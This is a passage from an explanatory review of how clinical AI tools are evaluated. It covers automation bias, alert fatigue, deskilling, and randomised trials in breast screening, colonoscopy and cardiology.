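To prepare for retraining, hospitals can record when staff acted on a warning, then either give the software that information or leave those patients out of the new data. Both options helped in the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, but neither fully restored performance. Leaving patients out also removes many of the high-risk people the software most needs to learn from. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that a prediction influenced, but deaths that followed from doctors' own pessimism would remain in the data. Liley and colleagues discuss keeping a group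 of patients for whom staff never see the score, which provides retraining data that the score hasn't affected. If the tool works, however, those patients miss its benefit.

Randomising access to the prediction is the most direct way to find out whether a tool helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some clinicians see the forecasts and others don't. In the blood pressure example, such a trial would show that the tool helped even though its forecasts looked wrong, because there would be 15 events per 100 flagged patients with the tool and 30 without it. A trial of the forecast of death, which looked 95% right, would show that the tool caused deaths. If clinicians without the forecast treated their patients as usual, 40 patients per 100 would survive, compared with 5 per 100 with the tool.

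These trials can take years, and by the time they end the developer may have changed the software or doctors may have a better treatment. An average benefit can also hide harm to a small group, such as the transplant patients refused ECMO. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) proposes using an earlier trial to calculate a range for a new model's effect without running another trial. The method assumes, among other things, that when a model is more accurate, its correct predictions do at least as much good as those of a less accurate model, and its wrong ones at least as much harm. This is plausible in radiology, the paper's example, because a scan has a right answer whatever doctors do next. The assumption is harder to apply to a forecast of death, because doctors can make the forecast come true by acting on it.

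## What clinicians do with the tool's advice

A forecast can change a patient's care only if a clinician acts on it. Clinicians reject some correct advice and accept some incorrect advice, so knowing a tool's accuracy is not enough to work out how accurate clinicians will be when they use it.

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, such as whether a scan shows cancer, and is right about 900 of them. A doctor who would be right about 800 without help accepts 90% of the correct advice and 60% of the incorrect advice:

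| | Doctor accepts the advice | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (900 patients) | 810 correct decisions | 90 mistakes |
| Tool is wrong (100 patients) | 60 mistakes | 40 correct decisions |

The doctor is now right about 850 patients, 50 more than without the tool but 50 fewer than the tool alone. To do better than the tool, the doctor would have to overrule it for more patients when it is wrong than when it is right, which is hard when the tool is usually right. Even a doctor who caught all 100 of its errors would lose the entire gain by also overruling one in nine of its correct answers.

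### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence or one's own judgement should overrule it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

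| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures compare mammograms that had right suggestions with others that had wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of tools in use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The effect of the high error rate is hard to predict, because radiologists might trust a more accurate tool more and so check it less.

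*Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, made the more useful comparison, between the same readers with and without AI. It recruited ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. Of the cancers the AI had missed, readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. With AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors among the 60 examinations, so the result is a poor guide to how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

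The same readers coped well with false alarms, according to an editorial that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes. This difference makes sense because a reader can inspect the spot that a false alarm marks and dismiss it. When the tool misses a cancer, the reader has no mark to check, and an experienced reader may take the lack of one as a sign that the breast is healthy.

Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six invented cases to 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and let them consult ChatGPT if they wished. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. This group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with error-free suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, so the errors presumably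 lowered the scores of those who read them by more than the group average suggests. The training clearly didn't fully protect the doctors, but it may have helped. The trial can't show whether it did because, as Sánchez points out, there were no untrained doctors for comparison.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases, so some of the harm may have little to do with whether advice comes from a machine.

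### Dismissing right advice

The opposite problem is alert fatigue, in which staff who have seen many false alarms pay less attention to the next one. It can make a sensitive tool less useful than a less sensitive one. In the earlier screening example, the tool raised 90 true alarms and 990 false ones. If staff follow up only a third of them and can't tell which are true, they will find about 30 of the 100 ill people. A tool with a sensitivity of only 60% but a specificity of 99% would raise 60 true alarms and 99 false ones. If staff follow up four-fifths of these, they will find about 48 ill people. These follow-up rates are invented, but an accuracy study can't supply real ones because no staff respond to the alarms in it.

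A high rate of ignored alerts doesn't prove that staff are making mistakes. At the Boston-area hospitals where the second Epic sepsis model raised 24 false alerts for every true one, staff who ignored every alert would have been right 96% of the time. To find out whether ignoring alerts harms patients, researchers have to check what happened to the patients whose alerts were true, and whether staff had already begun treating them.

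Clinicians also dismiss advice for practical reasons that better advice would not fix. Dijk and colleagues randomly assigned 13 of 26 departments at three German university hospitals to use software that judges whether a doctor's request for a scan is appropriate. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests* reports that few doctors changed a request the software had classed as inappropriate, and a few switched to an even less appropriate test. The effect on inappropriate requests was 1.3 percentage points, which chance could explain. AuntMinnie's *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders* reports that users found the software slow and that it often lacked the reason they wanted to give for a scan.

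Specialists overrule AI image readers too. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and the programme has a procedure for settling disagreements. Particle News' *AI tools boost breast cancer detection in NHS studies cutting reading workloads* reports that in NHS research that used AI as one of the readers, people overruled it in 93 cases in which it was right. That is only one cell of the table above. If they had also overruled it in 200 cases in which it was wrong, their judgement would have improved the result.

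### Clinicians with AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The published version covers 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. It did best in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content.

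A clinician and tool together can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than the clinician alone. The doctor in the invented example did worse than the tool, but the patients were still better off than they would have been without it. The finding does suggest that medicine will often be an unfavourable case for combining the two, because diagnosis means choosing an answer rather than creating something, and hospitals mostly want tools that are more accurate than their staff at a particular task. When the tool is better, clinicians have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake. Drafting a letter to a patient is a more promising task for a combination.

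*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the experiments gave people too little opportunity to learn when to rely on the AI. This is a fair criticism of short experiments, and the pooled average may well understate what experienced users can achieve. But many clinicians also get little feedback at work. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI warning may not hear about the cancer for years, if ever.

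Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a particularly large gap between GPT-4 and the doctors using it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases, while doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors who couldn't scored 74%. Sometimes, though, a tool fails to help because it has little to add, not because doctors are stubborn.

That seems to be what happened in the ALLIANCE trial, which prompted news reports in September 2026 that certified diagnostic software had made doctors faster but no more accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that the primary paper, by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), is a preprint. The researchers randomly assigned 82 doctors at seven hospitals in two countries to diagnose difficult rheumatology cases with either conventional search tools or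 Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis.

| | Conventional tools | Prof. Valmed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis before using the tools | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| Correct first diagnosis afterwards | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Time per case | 206 seconds | 94 seconds |

On its own, Prof. Valmed also put the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*. Doctors would have done no better by copying its first choice every time. But they could have done better by choosing well among its top three suggestions, which included the correct diagnosis in 47.6% of cases.

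Saving nearly two minutes per case would be valuable if accuracy were unaffected. The trial found no significant difference in accuracy, but that doesn't prove there was none. The researchers also reported overconfidence and signs of over-reliance, so doctors may have saved some of that time by checking less. Doctors using Prof. Valmed rated the quality of their support more highly than the other group did, without being significantly more accurate, which is a good reason not to judge such tools by user satisfaction.

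### Loss of skill

Relying on a tool may also make clinicians worse at working without it. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

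*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5).

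Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. If so, some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in these trials often alternate between working with and without the software, and a loss of skill would lower the detection rate in the comparison group. In the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which was higher than the 22.4% doctors achieved without it after AI was introduced, but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before.

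The study was observational, though, and the centres also became busier during it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The new patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. Either would explain why detection was lower than before even when the AI was on, which a loss of unaided skill explains less easily.

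The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they couldn't fully adjust for differences in risk. Oddly, the five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to the same 22.4%. Some of the highest early rates may have been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

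Later studies have not found a loss of skill, but neither of the following two rules one out. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

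| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. But the uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last period, while the Polish doctors were still switching between working with it and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary.

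In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms, so its doctors worked both with and without it. Their adenoma detection without AI didn't decline over three years. However, doctors tend to improve over that time, which could hide a small loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team accepts that the studies of skill loss differ too much to support a firm conclusion.

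On this evidence, a loss of skill is possible but unproven, even in colonoscopy. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then comparing how both groups perform without it. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American there is no established way to prevent skill loss.

### Should a clinician check every answer?

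The usual response to the risks of medical AI is to leave the final decision to a clinician. Supporters can point to mistakes that people caught, such as the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, and to the breast-screening readers who dismissed false alarms. Clinicians can also examine the patient and may know things that aren't in the record. If something goes wrong, an identifiable person is responsible.

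Critics reply that clinicians are often poor safeguards, and that some tasks should be given to the AI alone or divided between the AI and the clinician. They can cite the experiments on automation bias, in which readers followed AI errors they were supposed to catch, and the pooled result that humans and AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. Making clinicians responsible may also be unfair to them. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable both for following wrong advice and for rejecting right advice. The body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

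The best evidence for letting AI work alone comes from screening people with diabetes for eye disease. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 participants in which a system that needed no specialist to check its results had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It would miss about 13 of every 100 people with the disease. Using it could be worse for patients who would otherwise see a good specialist, but much better for those who would otherwise have no eye examination. Because this is a narrow task with a clear answer, the result gives little support for letting a chatbot diagnose chest pain.

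In breast screening, clinicians and AI could divide the work by having AI replace the second human reader. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that when an NHS analysis tested this on 115,973 stored scans, the cancer detection rate rose from 7.54 to 9.33 per 1,000 women. Particle News reports an estimated 32% to 40% reduction in human readings. If the human reader records a judgement before seeing the AI's, automation bias can't affect it. But the two will sometimes disagree, and if a person settles those cases, some of the extra cancers may still be missed, as the 93 wrongly overruled cases suggest, though results from stored scans can't show how many.

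Much of this dispute depends on how easily a clinician can tell good advice from bad, which varies by task. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in colonoscopy and mammography than in open-ended diagnosis because a doctor can check a marked spot at a glance, whereas checking a diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, but it fits the results so far. The software's explanations may not help clinicians much in judging its advice. Many are approximations that a separate method produces after the answer, and Sánchez warns that a persuasive one can increase trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

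Studies of oversight also tend to leave out what happens when a tool suddenly stops working, which is when oversight might matter most. A doctor would probably have noticed that the Toronto kidney reader was classifying every kidney as obstructed. Subtler failures, such as the cases that the first Epic sepsis model missed, are harder to notice. The editorial on the eye-tracking study warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. It recommends regular local audits, which, unlike a radiologist reading one scan at a time, can compare hundreds of the tool's answers with patients' later diagnoses.

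## Randomised trials of imaging, ECG and alert systems

A randomised trial measures the combined effect of a tool and the clinicians who use it, so the result reflects any correct warnings they ignore and any wrong ones they follow. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023 in which AI influenced the care of real patients. Most were small, with a median of 359 patients, and 54 took place at a single centre. Researchers ran 27 of the 86 trials in the US and 26 in China.

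Gastroenterology accounted for 37 of the trials and radiology for only 11, although about three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are for radiology. Surgery and cardiology had five each. One reason may be that radiologists can read the same scan with and without AI, which gives a fair comparison of accuracy without a trial. Doctors can't repeat a bowel examination in this way once they have removed the growths they found.

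The trials tested AI against these primary endpoints, the outcomes that researchers choose as the main test:

| Primary endpoint | Trials | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 35 |
| Management of care | 18 | 17 |
| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 |
| Clinicians' decisions | 7 | 6 |
| All | 86 | 70 |

A success rate of 81% is suspiciously high, and Han and colleagues warn that some unfavourable trials probably went unpublished. More than half of the trials measured what clinicians found. Even the trials on management of care often measured things such as how long a patient's blood sugar stayed within a target range.

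Newer reviews cover single fields. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies published up to the end of 2025, six of them randomised trials. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. One of these tested software that showed physiotherapists similar past cases of muscle and joint pain, and patients given usual care did better on one measure of physical function. In another trial, software that searched medical records for signs of dementia didn't increase new diagnoses when clinics used it alone (10.3%, against 12.4% with usual care). The rate was 15.4% in clinics that combined it with a patient questionnaire.

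### Breast screening in Sweden

Sánchez considers the randomised evidence strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy. The main breast-screening trial, MASAI, enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. For a randomly chosen half of the women, software called Transpara first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read the remaining 7%.

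The radiologists could see the software's risk score. For mammograms scoring 8 or more, they could also display marks around suspicious spots, but they were told to read the images without the marks first. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that they wanted the scores to make radiologists less likely to recall low-risk women needlessly or overlook cancer in high-risk ones. The software put 1.2% of examinations in its highest risk category, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They still used their own judgement and recalled only 39% of them.

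The figures on cancers between screenings, sensitivity and specificity come from the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
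| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. In two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, adding AI increased detection by only 4% to 5%. Those studies used AI differently, for example to send suspicious cases to a meeting of two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues think the differences in procedure and software may explain part of the gap. A hospital that buys Transpara but uses it differently therefore can't count on the same result.

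### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI's primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others are new and fast-growing. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, so a method that missed more of them could do serious harm.

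The researchers used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This made sense because AI saved almost half of the radiologists' readings and would have been useful even if it only matched standard screening. They decided in advance to count AI as non-inferior if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. That margin is a matter of judgement, and at the rate in the comparison group it corresponds to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

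The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI passed because 18% is below the 20% limit. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the range is equivalent to anything from about 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to about 32 more. The trial showed that AI is unlikely to make interval cancers much more common, but not that it prevents them. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless describes the 12% as a reduction that AI achieved, and the radiologist it interviewed called it clinically relevant.

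### Overdiagnosis and deaths

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here means the share of known cancers that were found at screening rather than in the interval afterwards. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

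| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | 76 more |
| Interval cancers (approximate) | 82 | 93 | 11 fewer |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 | 65 more |

Because the women were assigned to groups at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Luck may account for some of the 65 extra cases. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found only later, or that would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may save lives and finding the second kind is overdiagnosis, but both raise the measured sensitivity.

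Most of the extra cancers found with AI were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists in both groups found just three cases of the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, a growth confined to the milk ducts that is a common source of overdiagnosis. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Radiologists found about as many tumours larger than 2 cm with AI (44) as without it (48). Among the interval cancers, 38 in the AI group were that large, compared with 48 in the other group, which is encouraging but could be chance.

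Later screening rounds could help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the AI group in the next round, and the gap of 65 should shrink. An excess that lasts for many years would point to overdiagnosis.

MASAI can't show whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer, because two years of follow-up is too short and the number of deaths would be small even after ten. If one in ten of the 355 women with cancer in the comparison group died of it within ten years, that would be about 36 deaths, and AI would have to prevent about two-fifths of them for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

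The trial also used only one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women for further tests. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms. A much larger English trial, EDITH, should show whether AI helps elsewhere. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun.

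### Using AI to choose who gets an MRI scan

AI can also pick out women who might benefit from a further scan even though their mammogram looked clear. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, in which researchers invited women whose AI risk score was in the top 6.9%. The researchers then decided at random which of the women who agreed to take part would have an MRI scan.

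*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the main results for 1,315 women followed for 27 months. The researchers counted interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. They found 4.8 of these per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. The relative difference is very large, but its exact size is uncertain because the rates imply only about 20 such cancers in total.

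This result is mainly evidence for MRI, because AI had selected the women in both groups. To test the AI, researchers would need to compare it with another way of choosing women for the same number of scans. An earlier trial, DENSE, allows a rough comparison. It gave MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, and interval cancers fell by 4.1 per 1,000, compared with 19.4 per 1,000 in ScreenTrustMRI. AI may well be better than breast density at finding the women who need a scan, but the two trials also differed in country, period and methods.

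### Colonoscopy

All 37 gastroenterology trials that Han and colleagues found tested software that analyses video during an examination and assists the doctor. All but one had a primary endpoint such as how many growths doctors found or missed. Results were favourable in 29 trials. These figures cover all of gastroenterology, not just colonoscopy. Four groups ran 24 of the trials, and three of those groups were companies: Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm.

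The extra findings often lengthen examinations. Of the 32 trials that reported examination times, 12 found significantly longer examinations with AI and two found shorter ones. Removing more growths and checking false alarms both take time.

It is still uncertain whether the software prevents bowel cancer. Patients are less likely to develop it if their doctors find adenomas more often, but those doctors may also be more careful in other ways, such as removing each growth completely. If the extra growths found with the software are mostly tiny ones that would seldom have become cancerous, it could raise the detection rate without preventing many cancers. Patients would still face the small risk of bleeding from each removal, and perhaps an earlier repeat examination.

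A trial with bowel cancer as its endpoint would need far more patients than one measuring adenoma detection. Detecting a rise in the adenoma detection rate from 25% to 30% takes about 1,250 patients in each arm. If 5 in 1,000 patients would otherwise develop bowel cancer over ten years and AI reduced this to 4, a trial would need to follow about 70,000 patients in each arm for a decade to detect the difference.

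### Heart disease: the pooled results

In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials published up to April 2026. The trials had 1,685,717 patients in total, but 92% of them were in one British trial of AI stethoscopes. The median trial had 455 patients.

AI had a significant benefit on the primary endpoint in 22 of the 31 trials. Most of these endpoints were process measures, such as the number of new diagnoses or the time an examination took. Only three trials had death, a new heart attack or stroke, or the return of a disease as their primary endpoint. Ong and colleagues rated seven trials at low risk of bias, 15 as raising some concerns and nine at high risk, often because patients and staff knew who had the AI.

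They pooled results where several trials had measured the same thing. A risk ratio below 1 means that the event was less common with AI:

| Outcome and type of tool | Trials | Patients | Effect of AI (uncertainty range) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events, image-based support | 3 | 23,218 | Risk ratio 0.74 (0.58–0.96) | Low |
| Heart failure diagnoses, AI-read ECGs | 4 | 1,590,642 | Risk ratio 1.22 (0.70–2.14) | Low |
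| Atrial fibrillation diagnoses | 2 | 2,373 | Risk ratio 1.27 (0.49–3.28) | Very low |
| Use of heart ultrasound after an AI-read ECG | 2 | 36,272 | Risk ratio 1.03 (0.69–1.53) | Very low |
| Systolic blood pressure, phone apps | 3 | 621 | 3.2 mm Hg lower (0.9–5.5 lower) | Low |

The apps had no clear effect on diastolic blood pressure or body mass index. "Low certainty" means the true effect could differ substantially from the estimate.

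The most striking result is for major cardiovascular events, with about 11 fewer per 1,000 patients. It is limited as a general finding about image-based AI, because more than nine-tenths of the patients came from a trial in China by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which tested a decision support system for people who had just had a stroke. The other two trials tested software that uses CT scans to estimate blood flow through the heart's arteries, but they were so small that the pooled figure provides little evidence about that software.

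Ong and colleagues report that the pooled result stops being statistically significant if any one of the three trials is left out. This is a weak reason to doubt the result. Removing even a tiny trial can have this effect, because their statistical method gives extremely wide uncertainty ranges when only two trials remain. The Chinese trial, which assigned the system to groups rather than individual patients and included 21,603 patients, was significant by itself. Over three months, the rate of new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease was 26% lower with the system (uncertainty range 7% to 42%). This is some of the best evidence that an AI tool can improve patient outcomes, but the trial needs repeating in other countries.

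### AI-read ECGs and stethoscopes

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can't normally tell from an ECG how strongly the heart is pumping, but AI can pick up patterns that suggest weak pumping, which an ultrasound can then confirm.

Yao and colleagues (2021) tested AI alerts for a weak heart with 358 clinicians and 22,641 patients at 45 Mayo Clinic practices in the US. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians who received the alerts diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of their patients within 90 days, compared with 1.6% for other clinicians. Among patients the AI rated as likely to have a weak heart, 49.6% in the alert group had an ultrasound, compared with 38.1% in the other group, and 19.5% were diagnosed, compared with 14.5%. About half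 of the likely cases in the alert group still had no ultrasound, so some of the tool's potential remained unused.

Two other trials had similar results. Tsai and colleagues (2025) found a 50% higher rate of new diagnoses with AI among 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan. Among about 1,200 pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria, Adedinsewo and colleagues (2024) found that screening with an AI stethoscope and an AI-read ECG detected weak hearts in 4.1% of women, compared with 2.0% under usual care.

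The British trial's estimate was in the opposite direction. Kelshiker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some general practices to receive AI stethoscopes, which also record an ECG, and training in using them. They counted new heart failure diagnoses in the medical records of 1,553,175 patients. The rate was 6% lower in the practices with the stethoscopes, and the uncertainty range, from 14% lower to 2% higher, rules out all but a very small increase.

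The stethoscopes may still be able to detect heart failure. Most of the 1.55 million patients were presumably never examined with one during the trial. Kelshiker and colleagues tested whether handing out stethoscopes and training leads to more diagnoses, which is what a health service needs to know before buying them. Yao and colleagues counted only patients who had an ECG, so the AI had a chance to help every one of them. Pooling the two kinds of trial averages the answers to two different questions. Without the British trial, the risk ratio for new diagnoses is 1.36, with a range from 1.00 to 1.85.

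In an English trial of software for finding atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, the result depended on which patients the researchers counted. Hill and colleagues (2022) used the software to pick out high-risk patients from medical records and invited half of them for tests. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related condition in 9.4% of those who came, compared with 4.9% of the high-risk patients who received usual care. Among everyone invited, including those who stayed away, the figure was 5.6%, and chance could easily explain the difference from usual care.

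The second comparison is the fair one, because people who accept an invitation may differ from those who don't. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues list the trial among those that improved diagnosis, based on the first comparison, while Ong and colleagues list it as having no significant effect. Reviews covering the same trials can therefore differ in how many they count as successful.

### Alerts for patients at risk of dying

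Lin and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few trials of an AI alert with death as the primary endpoint, with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients at hospitals in Taiwan. The software used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of dying, and in the intervention group it alerted the doctor if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients.

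This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the estimated reduction in the death rate ranges from 1% to 30%, so the benefit could be very small. It is also hard to believe that only 0.2% of high-risk patients in the alert group died of heart-related causes, compared with 2.4% in the other group. No known treatment prevents nine in ten of these deaths just because a doctor learns of the risk sooner, so chance or the way doctors recorded causes of death probably explains part of the gap. Several of the researchers also declared a financial interest in the system. The trial is a good reason to test the alert again elsewhere, with researchers who have no such interest.

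Staff who are watching for sepsis diagnose milder cases, which weakened the before-and-after study of the first Epic model and is also a problem for trials of sepsis alerts. Random assignment alone doesn't remove this problem, because the alert would still change who gets the diagnosis in one arm. Researchers have to compare deaths among all the patients they assigned, as Lin and colleagues did, or among patients who meet a definition of sepsis that doesn't depend on what staff suspected.

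Other alerts aim to prompt a particular action. Han and colleagues describe a trial where predictions of which cancer patients were likely to die led oncologists to talk more often with patients about their wishes. In another trial, software that identified people with atrial fibrillation and a high risk of stroke did not lead doctors to prescribe more blood thinners.

### From detection to survival

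A tool that finds disease can save a life only if the finding leads to timely, effective treatment. Some heart trials measured steps between detection and survival. Sandhu and colleagues (2022) used AI to find calcium deposits in the heart's arteries on chest scans taken for other reasons. When the researchers notified clinicians, 51.2% of patients received a statin prescription, compared with 6.9% under usual care. Yang and colleagues (2023) tested a program that estimates blood flow from CT scans. Among patients who then had a wire passed into their heart arteries to examine them, the share with no serious blockage fell from 46.2% to 28.3%.

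AI can also speed up emergency care. In another Taiwanese trial, with 43,234 patients, software checked ECGs for heart attacks that need immediate treatment. The median time from arrival in the emergency department to reopening the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the software and 96 minutes without it. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) found that clot removal started about 11 minutes sooner when software checked brain scans for large clots and alerted the team through a phone app.

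| Endpoint | Better with AI | No clear difference, or not known |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Breast cancers (6.4 v 5.0 per 1,000); weak hearts (2.1% v 1.6%); most gastroenterology trials | Heart failure in practices given stethoscopes; dementia, using the software alone |
| Treatment decisions | Statin prescriptions (51.2% v 6.9%); fewer unnecessary heart procedures | Blood thinners for atrial fibrillation |
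| Speed of treatment | Heart attacks (14 minutes faster); strokes (11 minutes faster) | |
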